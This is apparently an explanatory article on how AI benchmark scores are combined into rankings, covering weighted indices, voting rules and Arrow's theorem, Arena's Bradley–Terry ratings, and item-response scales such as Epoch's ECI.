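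Carbon's accuracy is 58%. Opus's is about 65% if the test's headline score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, a formula that fits Carbon's figures. On that estimate, moving the 5% weight from not guessing to accuracy would put Opus ahead by about 1.3 points, and rounding wouldn't change the order. Someone who needs reliable answers could reasonably object to that change, but someone who wants to know how much a model is capable of might support it because declining to guess doesn't demonstrate knowledge.

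Claude Fable 5.2's lead of about three points over GPT-6.2 Astra looks safer. Artificial Analysis has Astra ahead on Terminal-Bench-Science, but even with a ten-point lead there, Astra would rank first only if that test carried about 35% of the total weight, more than double its current share.

Changing the tests in an index can matter more than adjusting their weights. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that model tied with GPT-6 Astra at 53 in September. On version 5 of the index, Argon scores 50 and Astra 57. The same update widened the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model (one whose developer lets others download it) from 3 points to 12, though that model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was not yet available to download. Most of the increase came from the new tests, but readers comparing open and closed models could have mistaken it for a sudden setback for open ones.

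Totals from different versions of the index aren't comparable. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 when Artificial Analysis (2026) updated the index in August, but Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* gives it 51 on a later version, though the model hadn't become worse. Average costs also change between versions. GPT-6 Astra's nearly doubled with version 5, to $6.24 a task.

### Weight and influence

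A test's weight is a poor guide to how much it affects the ranking. The gap a test creates between two models on the index is its weight times the difference between their scores on that test. FrontierCode has 15% of the weight, but its top four models at launch scored within four points of each other, so it could separate them by at most 0.6 points on the index. The component that rewards not guessing has a third of that weight and separated Carbon from Opus by nearly two points.

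In *Ratings and Rankings: Voodoo or Science?* (2013), Paolo Paruolo, Michaela Saisana and Andrea Saltelli measure a component's importance by how much the variance of the index would fall, on average, if that component were held fixed. They found that importance often differed from the published weights in several well-known rankings of universities and countries. Correlation between components is one cause, because a component that rises and falls with the others gets some of their influence.

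When the relationship between a component and the index is a straight line, their measure is the squared correlation between the two. In the invented table, equal weights give 0.74 for both coding and cybersecurity, 0.38 for mathematics and 0.15 for biology. Biology's correlation with the index is negative, so models that are better at biology tend to rank lower. A reader who saw "25% biology" would hardly expect that, though four models are too few for a serious estimate.

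The choice of questions has a similar effect. CritPt v2 has 70 questions, but the index leaves out the 30 that seven leading models solved on every attempt when the test was launched. If Opus and Astra would both get those 30 right, including them would narrow Astra's lead from 11 points to about 6. Leaving them out makes the test better at separating strong models, but it also gives physics nearly twice as much influence over how this pair compares. With 40 questions, scores between 60% and 70% can have a standard error of seven or eight points, so giving physics more influence also adds noise.

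### Redundant tests

When every test has equal weight, a capability with more tests counts for more in the average. If somebody adds a second mathematics test to the invented table and every model gets the same score as on the first, the averages become 64 for A and 67 for B. B now leads, even though the added test gave no new information about either model.

*Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) proposes a way to limit this. The method converts a written description of each benchmark into a vector and measures how similar the vectors are, from 0 for unrelated descriptions to 1 for identical ones. Each benchmark's weight is 1 divided by the sum of its similarities to every benchmark on the list, including itself. A benchmark unrelated to all the others has a sum of 1 and keeps its full weight, while two identical benchmarks that are unrelated to the rest have sums of 2 and get half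 each.

Coding and cybersecurity have a correlation of 0.99 in the invented table, and their descriptions would probably be similar. If their similarity is s and the other capabilities are unrelated, coding and cybersecurity each get a weight of 1/(1 + s) before the weights are scaled to add up to 1. A's lead over B is then proportional to 40/(1 + s) − 30, so B overtakes A once s exceeds one third. D overtakes C once s exceeds about 0.14. If coding and cybersecurity count as complete duplicates (s = 1), B beats A by 65.0 to 61.7.

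Lin and Lin tested the method on 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, about a tenth of all possible scores. They fitted a curve to each benchmark to put easy and hard ones on one ability scale, then listed some benchmarks several times to see how far models would move in the ranking. The average model moved 1.95 places with equal weights and 0.63 with their weights.

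The method protects against repeated entries but doesn't otherwise produce a better ranking. Lin and Lin also tested how well each ranking predicted the order of models on benchmarks left out of it. On the larger of two groups of benchmarks, the rank correlation was 0.802 with their weights and 0.799 with equal weights, a difference that could easily be chance. Using the full list of benchmarks instead of a selected ten helped more, raising the correlation by about 0.035 under either system, so dropping similar tests to avoid duplication can discard useful evidence.

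Missing scores can also change how much a skill counts. Suppose there are four nearly identical coding tests, each with a quarter of the normal weight, and a developer reports only one. Coding then counts for far less in that model's score than in the score of a model with all four results. In some of Lin and Lin's trials, this effect made their weights less stable than equal weights. They solved the problem in their controlled trials by calculating each model's weights from only the tests it had taken.

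Two tests with similar descriptions may still measure different things, and a field may have many tests because it matters. A company that mostly writes software might be happy for coding to count four times. Reducing the weight of a field with many tests makes sense if it has that many only because researchers found it easy to test, but the descriptions the formula is based on don't show whether that is the reason.

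### Choosing the weights

Equal weights are the usual default, mainly because they are simple and look neutral. But they depend on how the list is divided, as the second mathematics test shows. Artificial Analysis partly avoids this by fixing the weight of each category, so another coding test would take weight only from the existing coding tests. Category boundaries still matter. If coding and cybersecurity were combined into one of three equally weighted categories, B would beat A by the same 65.0 to 61.7.

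Another approach bases the weights on how people will use the models. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indices for professions such as law and medicine, with weights that depend on how often each capability comes up in the field's real tasks. In the finance and accounting index, for instance, office projects count for 30% and business knowledge for 25%. The frequencies draw on a classification of work similar to O*NET, the US government's database of occupations.

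Kan and colleagues think that is a mistake for an index meant to track the best models. They argue that many ordinary tasks already don't justify the price of a top model, and that the effects of AI will be concentrated in a few fields. Their GDPx benchmark therefore leaves out government and real estate but includes quantitative trading and AI research. This choice seems right for measuring progress at the frontier, though it depends on a forecast of where AI will matter most. An index that weights tasks by how often a law firm does them would be more useful to that firm when it chooses software.

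Experts can also set the weights directly. In what the OECD handbook calls budget allocation, each expert divides 100 points among the components, and the index uses the average allocation as its weights. Suppose three experts give mathematics 20, 30 and 45 points and split the rest equally. The average for mathematics is 31.7, just under the critical weight, and A wins. If the third expert had given it 46, B would have won. Experts also tend to allocate points by how important they think a capability is, while the weights of an arithmetic mean determine how much of a gain in one capability's score makes up for a one-point loss in another's.

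Statistical methods compute weights from the scores rather than from such judgements. Principal component analysis, the best known, finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models. If every column of the invented table is first scaled to the same spread, the method gives biology a negative weight, about −0.85 times the weight on coding, so D would raise its index score by getting worse at biology. The combination that varies most between the models in a sample may have little to do with what anyone values. In Lin and Lin's larger comparison, weights from this method predicted the left-out benchmarks with a correlation of 0.652, compared with 0.765 for a plain average of standardised scores. Some of the shortfall probably comes from replacing missing scores, which were nine in ten of the total, with averages, because a related method that used only the observed scores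 reached 0.779.

The last option is to infer the weights from people's preferences between whole models. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, inferred weights for individual questions this way, using data on more than 4,000 models. Each model's score sᵢ is a weighted sum of its results. For every pair in which model i is preferred to model j, the fitting procedure adds a penalty of log(1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))), which is large when the weights put the pair in the wrong order. It then adjusts the weights to minimise the total penalty.

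The weights were tested on models with over 70 billion parameters, none of which had been used in the fitting. Unweighted benchmarks put 54% of pairs in the preferred order for helpfulness, close to the 50% expected by chance. The single task that best matched the preferences reached 68%, and the fitted weights reached 78%. With a different source of preferences, the fitted weights reached only 62%, no better than the best single task.

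The preferences came from reward models, programs that predict how people would rate an answer. The experiment therefore shows that weights can reproduce a known ranking on new models, but not that real users would agree with the result. It used around 1,000 models and 5,000 questions, although 20 models would have been enough if the researchers had known in advance which to pick. A buyer has far less data. If the buyer has said only that B is better than A, a weight of 33% on mathematics fits that statement as well as a weight of 90%, and the two weights can rank the next pair in opposite orders.

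### Reasons to use an index anyway

None of these methods produces weights that everyone has to accept, but most decisions about what to buy or regulate are made without such weights anyway. A company that can deploy only one model has to choose between A and B. If it publishes its weights, others can see the trade-offs it made and recalculate the ranking with their own. An official who looks at four columns of scores and picks B has also made a trade-off, but others can't check it because the weights were never stated.

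An index also makes better use of noisy data than dominance does. If four independent tests each have a standard error of 4.9 points, their average has a standard error of about 2.5. More tests reduce this error further, but each one makes dominance harder to establish. The index reflects the size of every lead. If C scored three points higher in mathematics, A would no longer dominate C, but A's lead on the equal-weight index would only fall from 14.25 to 13.5.

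An index can also provide the single scale needed to track trends, as long as the tests stay the same or old versions can be linked to new ones. Artificial Analysis released a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 to track capability over time on one continuous scale. Readers also need to compare models at known settings, since Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, a much larger difference than any of the reweightings above would produce.

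An index is less misleading when the profile appears next to it. Raschka (2026), who maintains a gallery of language-model designs, lists each model's official total beside its scores in the four categories. Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26.0, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general knowledge, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. The geometric mean of those four scores is 23.7. Either total might be useful for a quick comparison, but a laboratory that wants help with research would do better to look at the science score.

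## Can voting rules rank models without weights?

Voting rules rank models using only the order of their scores on each benchmark. The idea comes from social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Each benchmark counts as a voter, each model as a candidate, and the order of the scores as a ballot. In the invented table, coding and cybersecurity both give the ballot A, B, C, D. Mathematics gives B, A, C, D, and biology gives D, B, A, C. Nobody has to decide how many points of mathematics make up for a point of coding, or how to convert Elo ratings into percentages. The drawback, as with dominance, is that a one-point lead counts as much as a thirty-point lead.

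### Majority voting

The simplest rule compares models in pairs and ranks the one that scores higher on more benchmarks above the other. A and B each win two benchmarks, so they tie. Both beat C by four benchmarks to none and D by three to one, and C beats D by three to one. This gives a complete ranking, with A and B tied for first, C third and D last.

Majority voting can also produce a cycle. The models P, Q and R, which showed the problem with ignoring small deficits under dominance, have these scores:

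| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| P | 50 | 54 | 58 |
| Q | 58 | 50 | 54 |
| R | 54 | 58 | 50 |

P beats Q on tests 2 and 3, Q beats R on tests 1 and 3, and R beats P on tests 1 and 2. Each test ranks the three models without any contradiction, but the majority puts P above Q, Q above R and R above P. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. (The five-point tolerance gave a cycle in the opposite direction, because one large lead decided each comparison there, while two small leads decide it here.)

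In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found a real cycle among three older models on a formal logic test, using accuracy, speed and brevity as the voters. GPT-4 was more accurate than Qwen1.5, 65% to 49%, and gave shorter answers. Qwen1.5 was more accurate than GPT-3.5, which scored 40%, and also faster. But GPT-3.5 was faster than GPT-4 and gave shorter answers. The test is one of 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and the results came from HELM, a Stanford benchmark suite. Gordienko and colleagues searched the subjects for cycles and found them in 51, which shows that cycles are easy to find, not that most comparisons contain one.

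### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty isn't specific to majority voting. If there are at least three models and at least two benchmarks, no rule based only on the benchmarks' rankings can meet all five of these conditions:

| Condition | Meaning for benchmarks | Rule that breaks only this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for any rankings the benchmarks could produce | Majority voting, restricted to results that can't form cycles |
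| Social ordering | The result places every pair and has no cycles | Dominance, which leaves pairs unranked, or unrestricted majority voting |
| Weak Pareto | A model that is ahead on every benchmark ranks higher overall | Alphabetical order |
| Non-dictatorship | No single benchmark always decides the order, whatever the others show | Ranking by coding alone |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of two models depends only on how each benchmark orders those two | Points for each place in a ranking |

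The theorem applies only to rules that ignore the size of the leads. It shows that no such rule works for every possible set of results, but one can still rank a particular set of models sensibly, as majority voting did for the invented table.

Choosing a voting rule therefore means choosing which condition to give up. Alphabetical order is useless, and ranking by coding alone ignores most of the evidence. A buyer with a shortlist can accept a few unranked pairs, but a public leaderboard usually has to rank every model. Most leaderboards that use voting rules violate independence.

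### The Borda count

On each benchmark, the Borda count gives a model one point for every model it beats. With four models, first place is worth 3 points, second 2, third 1 and last 0. A gets 3 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 9 and B gets 2 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 9. C and D get 3 each, C from three third places and D from its win in biology. Some leaderboards report the mean win rate instead, which gives the same order when there are no ties within a benchmark. A wins 9 of its 12 comparisons, so its mean win rate is 75%.

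Now suppose a new model, E, scores 70 in coding, 40 in mathematics, 40 in biology and 30 in cybersecurity. A dominates E, so E cannot rank first. But the new totals are 13 for A, 12 for B, 6 each for C and D, and 3 for E. A is now ahead of B, although neither model's scores have changed. E's coding score falls between theirs, which widens A's lead over B in that column from one place to two.

A's developer could get this result by releasing E. B's developer could reply with a model that scores 70 in mathematics and comes last in everything else, which would restore the tie at 16 points each. A small change in an existing model's score can also change the result. In the original table, if C had scored 61 in mathematics instead of 58, A would have dropped to third place there, and B would have won by 9 points to 8.

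### Other voting rules

Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, proposed eight voting rules for benchmarks. Six of them give these results on the invented table:

| Rule | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Count first places | A; then B and D; then C |
| Borda | 3, 2, 1 and 0 points | A and B; then C and D |
| Dowdall | 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 points | A, B, D, C |
| Threshold | Fewest last places; for ties at the top, fewest in the bottom two | B, A, C, D |
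| Copeland | Majority wins minus majority losses | A and B; then C; then D |
| Minimax | Smallest worst defeat | A and B; then D; then C |

The other two are the Condorcet rule, which selects a model only if it beats every other model by majority, and the Baldwin rule, which repeatedly removes the model with the lowest Borda score and recalculates the scores. No model is a Condorcet winner here because A and B tie.

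None of the six rules uses explicit weights, but three rank D above C, two rank C above D, and Borda ties them. Plurality and Dowdall reward D for coming first in biology, while the threshold rule penalises it for coming last in everything else. Somebody who values specialists would choose a different rule from somebody who wants to avoid weak spots, so choosing a rule involves much the same judgement as choosing weights.

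Rofin and colleagues applied the rules to GLUE and SuperGLUE, two older sets of language-understanding tests. On GLUE, all the rules they compared chose the same winner as the average score, but the human baseline rose by as many as 13 places. On SuperGLUE, plurality, Dowdall and Copeland each chose a different winner from the average. Rofin and colleagues also built each leaderboard up from two systems, adding the rest in random order, and counted how often a new system changed the order of those already there. On GLUE, which had 30 systems, this happened about 8 times per run with Borda, 3 times with Copeland and never with the average.

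Copeland seems the better choice because it is more stable, though it left six of the GLUE systems tied. Minimax left 21 tied and plurality left 25, so those two rules barely rank the systems.

### Diversity and stability

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, tested how much adding models could change a leaderboard's order in the worst case. They took eleven benchmark suites that rank models by win rate and kept only the top fifth of the models in each. They then used an algorithm to search the remaining models for a group whose addition would change the order of the top models as much as possible. In over half the suites, at least one top model moved at least half the possible distance.

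Suites whose tests ranked the models more differently also tended to be less stable, with a correlation of 0.61 between disagreement and the share of pairs that changed order. The correlation was 0.96 for seven suites that average scores, but for these Zhang and Hardt used a different disturbance, replacing some of a test's correct answers with random ones. This keeps the models in the same expected order on that test but brings their scores closer together. They allowed up to 99% random answers, and sometimes more. In an average, 99% random answers have the same effect on the ranking as dividing the test's weight by 100, so this is a very severe check of stability.

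If every test ranks the models identically, neither adding a model nor changing the weights can reorder them, but a single test would have given the same ranking. When the tests disagree, the ranking depends on the method used to combine them.

### Equal votes are weights too

Giving each benchmark one vote weights them all equally, so the result depends on which benchmarks someone chose to list. A duplicate test acts as an extra voter. Adding the second mathematics test, which put B ahead on the average, also puts B ahead of A here, by three benchmarks to two under majority voting and by 12 points to 11 under the Borda count.

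Rofin and colleagues offer two ways to limit this. Related tests can share a single vote, or their rankings can be combined in a first round, with only the combined ranking going to a final. If coding and cybersecurity form a group, B beats A 7 points to 6 with either method. Somebody still has to decide which tests are related, just as the designer of a weighted index has to draw category boundaries.

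The Borda count also has trade-off rates, though nobody chooses them. C would earn one Borda point by gaining either three points in mathematics, which would move it past A, or six in coding, which would move it past B. If another twenty models scored between 58 and 61 in mathematics, the same three-point gain would earn C 21 Borda points. A small gain is therefore worth most where many models have similar scores, which is also where noise is most likely to change their order.

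### When majority voting works

Majority voting always meets the independence condition, because adding a model doesn't change how many benchmarks rank A above B. It would be an attractive rule if it were sure to avoid cycles. *Beyond Arrow* describes three patterns in the rankings, each of which is enough to prevent cycles, though the first two require an odd number of benchmarks.

- **Single-peaked rankings.** The models can stand in a line so that each measure has one favourite and ranks models lower the further they are from it on either side. For example, in a line ordered by size, speed might favour the smallest model and accuracy a larger one. Among any three models, the one in the middle then never comes last. P, Q and R don't fit on such a line because each of them comes last on one test.
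- **Group-separable rankings.** Any set of three or more models splits into two groups, and every measure puts one whole group above the other. Different measures may put different groups on top.
- **Nearly identical rankings.** Any two measures disagree about at most one pair of models.

The invented table fits the first two patterns. Its rankings are single-peaked along the line D, B, A, C. They are also group-separable, since D is always above or below all the others, and C is always below A and B. The table doesn't fit the third pattern because coding and biology rank four pairs in opposite orders.

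Gordienko and colleagues checked how often real results fit. They used HELM's MMLU data with 83 sets of models and various combinations of six measures, four of accuracy and two of efficiency (time and answer length). When three measures voted, the shares of cases that fitted were:

| Measures | Single-peaked | Group-separable | No majority cycles |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100% |
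| Two accuracy, one efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One accuracy, two efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

The first row is expected, because the four accuracy measures differ mainly in how strictly they match the text of an answer. The last row better indicates what would happen with tests of different capabilities, and almost a fifth of its cases had cycles. Most of the model sets contained only three to five models, and the patterns became rarer as the sets grew. The models are also old, and HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* ended new evaluations in June 2026.

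A leaderboard can still be useful when none of the patterns holds. Gordienko and colleagues examined 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning data. Only four fitted a pattern, but 40 gave a complete ranking without cycles. In another 21, one model beat all the others despite cycles lower down. For 18 of the remaining 19, they could produce a shortlist, the smallest group in which every member beats every model outside it. For P, Q and R, the shortlist would contain all three, so a buyer would have to choose on other grounds.

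### Training on the test

Voting rules have a practical advantage over averages because they limit how much a developer can gain from a few tests. Suppose D's developer trains it on the cybersecurity questions until it scores 100. Its average rises from 50 to 66.25, above A's 65. Under Borda, the same training brings D to only 6 points, behind A and B with 8 each.

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculated how many tests a developer would have to train on to take first place. It treated each model in turn as the cheat and assumed that training on a test raised the model's score on that test to 100% and changed nothing else. It used 22 models on MMLU and 4,507 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks. The table gives the number of subjects or tasks that the median model needed.

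| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Majority voting | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Win rate is clearly the hardest rule to manipulate for a typical model, but a typical model on a list of 4,507 is far from first place. Developers with models near the top are probably the most tempted to cheat, and on BIG-Bench Hard, majority voting was the hardest rule to manipulate for the models closest to winning. Under majority voting, 0.3% of models could reach first place by training on five tasks or fewer, compared with 0.5% under win rate and about 1% under the average.

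Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the set of tests that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard under Borda, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. This offers little protection in practice, because ordinary optimisation software solved both of their examples exactly. They acknowledge that their assumptions favour the cheat, because training on leaked questions may raise a score only partly and can make a model worse at other things.

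Their calculations also keep the list of models fixed, so they don't cover the trick of releasing a model like E. HELM originally used win rates to avoid averaging measures on different scales. In 2025 its new leaderboard switched to average scores, partly because win rates depended on which models were included and partly because small score differences could affect them too much. The switch seems reasonable for a leaderboard to which anyone can add models, but it makes training on the test easier.

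### Leaderboards from people's votes

On preference leaderboards, of which Arena is the best known, the voters are people. No user compares all the models, so there are no complete ballots to count. Arena instead fits the Bradley–Terry model, the formula with hidden scores that Shan and colleagues used to find fronts. On the Elo scale that Arena uses, the probability that model i beats model j is

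1/(1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400)),

where Rᵢ and Rⱼ are their ratings. A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 means odds of ten to one. The fitting procedure chooses the ratings that make the observed votes most probable.

Bradley–Terry makes a strong assumption by giving each model a single rating. Odds must then multiply along a chain, so if X beats Y at two to one and Y beats Z at three to one, X must beat Z at six to one. The predictions can never form a cycle, even if the votes do. Suppose three equally large groups of users rank P, Q and R as the three tests do. P then beats Q in two-thirds of votes, Q beats R in two-thirds, and R beats P in two-thirds. Bradley–Terry gives all three models the same rating, so it predicts 50% for every pair instead of two-thirds.

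This method's ranking also depends on which models are included. When every pair of models has received the same number of votes, Bradley–Terry ranks models by total wins, which gives the same order as Borda. If the four columns of the invented table were four equal groups of users, adding E would put A ahead of B on this kind of leaderboard too.

Arena now publishes a range of possible ranks beside each model's position, based on the confidence intervals of all the ratings. This helps readers see which differences may be due to chance. More votes will narrow the ranges, but users who want different things will still disagree.

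### Several rankings instead of one

In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) argue that such disagreement is large enough to make a single ranking a poor summary. They analysed about 89,000 decisive Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. The overall ranking predicted the actual winner with at least 70% probability in only about 11% of votes. This is partly because Arena tends to pair models of similar strength, but users in different languages also ranked the models differently. Grok-4 was among the top five overall but last in the ranking for Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew.

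Moondra and colleagues fitted a separate Bradley–Terry ranking for each language, language family, task type and combination of these that had at least 50 votes, which made 389 rankings including the overall one. They then looked for a small set of rankings that would cover most votes, counting a vote as covered if at least one ranking in the set gave its winner a high enough probability. Five rankings covered over 96% of votes, while the overall ranking alone covered 21% at the same threshold.

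The comparison favors the set of five rankings, because a vote counts as covered if any one of the five predicts it. A single ranking with huge gaps between the models, plus its reverse, would cover every decisive vote without describing anybody's preferences. The 96% is therefore weak evidence that users fall into five groups. A fairer test would assign each user a ranking in advance, for example by language, and then measure how well that ranking predicted new votes.

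The evidence about language is better, since rankings for single languages predicted their own group's votes more confidently than rankings for single types of task did. But the rankings were fitted to those same votes, and 50 votes are very few for ranking 52 models. Moondra and colleagues point out that in one small group, Italian creative writing, the method ranked four models even though only two of the six possible pairs had any votes. They also don't know who cast each vote, so they can't tell disagreement between people from one person's inconsistency.

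Even so, a separate ranking for German would probably be more useful to a German speaker than one that also counts votes from speakers of other languages. But a company choosing one model for customers in twenty countries would still have to combine the countries' rankings, and Arrow's theorem applies to that just as it applies to combining benchmark rankings.

### Averages and the common scale

The usual reply to Arrow is to keep the sizes of the score gaps, which voting rules discard. If a point means the same on every benchmark, one can average the scores. The average can't produce cycles, and A stays 2.5 points ahead of B whether or not E is in the table.

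But this works only if the scores are comparable. Rofin and colleagues note that adding accuracy to computing efficiency requires some way to convert one into the other. The same problem is less obvious when all the tests report percentages. As Zhang and Hardt point out, gains may be easier on one test than on another, and an average rewards the easier gains more.

Suppose the designers of the coding test double its length by adding tasks so easy that all four models solve every one. The coding scores become 90, 80, 77.5 and 70. The models' order in coding stays the same, so the Borda count and the majority results don't change. But A's lead over B in coding falls from 20 points to 10, which makes their averages equal at 67.5, even though neither model's coding ability has changed. Deciding which version of the test gives the right gap between them requires a measure of how hard the tasks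 are.

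## How do item-response models place AI models on one scale?

An item-response model estimates the difficulty of test items and the ability of test-takers together, using the record of who solved which items. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners needed to compare students who had sat different papers. Padding a test with hundreds of tasks that every AI model solves barely changes the gaps between the models' estimated abilities, because the fit can only place the difficulty of those tasks far below the ability of every model.

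### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

In the two-parameter version, the probability that a test-taker solves an item is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty on the same scale, and a is the item's discrimination, which sets how sharply success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the probability of success is 50%. When ability is one unit higher than difficulty, the probability is 88% if a is 2 and 62% if a is 0.5. The formula is close to the one Arena uses for votes, with a test item replacing one opponent.

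To estimate ability, the usual method picks the θ that makes the observed answers most probable. Let xⱼ be 1 if the test-taker solved item j and 0 if not. The logarithm of the probability of all the answers is then

Σ aⱼxⱼ(θ − bⱼ) − Σ log(1 + e^(aⱼ(θ − bⱼ))).

In the log-likelihood, ability and the answers appear together only in the term θ × Σ aⱼxⱼ. Two AI models that take the same items and get the same total, Σ aⱼxⱼ, therefore get the same ability estimate, even if they solved different items. The method is a weighted index in which each item's weight is its discrimination. The best-fitting θ is the value at which the expected total, Σ aⱼPⱼ, equals the actual total.

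Four items, all of difficulty 0, show how much this matters. Two have a discrimination of 2 and two have 0.5.

| Items solved | Number solved | Weighted total | Estimated ability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both with discrimination 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.86 |
| One of each kind | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |
| One with discrimination 2 | 1 | 2 | −0.24 |
| Both with discrimination 0.5 | 2 | 1 | −0.86 |

Three of these test-takers solved half the items, and their abilities range from −0.86 to 0.86. The test-taker who solved only one item ranks above one who solved two. Difficulty does not affect the total, so when everyone takes the same items, solving a hard item counts no more than solving an easy one with the same discrimination. Difficulty matters when people take different items.

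Discriminations are estimated from the test results rather than chosen. An item's discrimination is high if test-takers who do well on the other items tend to solve it and those who do poorly tend to fail it. An item's weight therefore depends on how closely its results match those on the rest of the test, which may have little to do with how useful the skill is.

If every question has the same discrimination (the Rasch model) and the four tests are equally long, only the number of correct answers counts, so the four models in the invented table keep the same order as on the plain average (A, B, C, D). A least-squares fit of the two-parameter curve to the log odds of the scores, with no negative discriminations allowed, gives the same order but different gaps. With A's ability set to 1 and the average to 0, B is at 0.34, C at −0.32 and D at −1.02. C and D nearly tied on the plain average,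 but they are far apart here because biology gets a discrimination of zero, so D's one strength no longer counts. Four models are far too few for a serious fit, but a fit to more models would treat a specialist in the same way if scores in its speciality tended to fall as scores on the other tests rose.

### From single questions to whole benchmarks

The ECI applies the same curve to whole benchmarks. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

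1/(1 + e^(−αb(Cm − Db))),

where Cm is the model's capability, Db is the benchmark's difficulty and αb is the benchmark's discrimination, which Epoch calls its slope. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. They reasoned that a score should rise roughly in line with capability except where a benchmark is much too easy or much too hard, and an S-shaped curve is a simple way to describe that. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard has a steep slope, and one with a wide mixture has a shallow slope.

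Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| Expected score | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---:|---:|
| At an ECI of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| At an ECI of 145 | 49% | 48% |
| At an ECI of 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI is better at separating two models near its own difficulty, while WeirdML still gives some information about models well above or below it.

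Fitting the scale means estimating every capability, difficulty and slope together. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The calculation omits missing scores and connects the rest through benchmarks that several models share. Suppose model X has taken only benchmark 1, model Y only benchmark 2, and model Z both, and that each benchmark has a slope of 0.1. Z scores 50% on benchmark 1 and 27% on benchmark 2, so benchmark 2 is ten points harder. X scores 73% on benchmark 1, which puts it ten points above Z. Y also scores 73%, but on the harder benchmark, which puts it twenty points above Z and therefore ten above X, even though X and Y have no benchmark in common.

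This works only if Z is equally good at both kinds of task. If Z is unusually weak at whatever benchmark 2 tests, the benchmark will look harder than it is and the fit will overrate Y. Using many connecting models reduces such errors, unless the models all share the same weakness.

Fitting to whole-benchmark scores also changes the weights. Ho and colleagues minimised the squared differences between actual and predicted scores, which makes a benchmark's weight in estimating a model's capability proportional to its slope times P(1 − P), where P is the predicted score. P(1 − P) is 0.25 at a score of 50% and just under 0.05 at 95%, so a benchmark counts about five times as much for a model in the middle of its range as for one near the top. The trade-off rates between benchmarks therefore differ from model to model, and a single list of weights like the one Artificial Analysis publishes could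 not show them.

The benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old language benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch fixed its ECI scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two models are 0.84 units apart in Ho and colleagues' results, so one of their units is about 24 ECI points.

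According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index now uses 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models. Anthropic's AECI follows the same method but adds internal benchmarks, as *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains.

### How well the scale fits

Ho and colleagues tested whether capabilities estimated from benchmarks predict time horizons, a measure from the research non-profit METR that gives the length of task an AI can complete half the time. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models. On the other models, the line explained 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85). GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, explained 75% by itself, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath explained 97%, but on only about ten models.

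That is decent evidence that the scale captures more than most single tests do, but weaker evidence about general ability, because METR's tasks are mostly software engineering and several benchmarks in the index also test coding.

The curve also reproduces individual scores fairly well. The average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40, though the curve was fitted to those same scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Each model has only one capability number, so when two models are each better on different benchmarks, the difference shows up as a pattern in the errors.

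Estimates for new benchmarks are less reliable. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the data cover only the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method then tends to overestimate the benchmark's difficulty.

Ho and colleagues' main result is that the best models gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. That yearly gain is about 13 ECI points, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The ten best models at the time were within about 0.2 units of one another, which is four to five months of progress at that rate. They also estimated that the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls about sixfold a year, which is faster than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

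### The Bayesian revision

In November 2026, Epoch replaced least squares with a Bayesian method but kept the same curve and two anchors. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry and Álvarez (2026) cite better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models as benefits.

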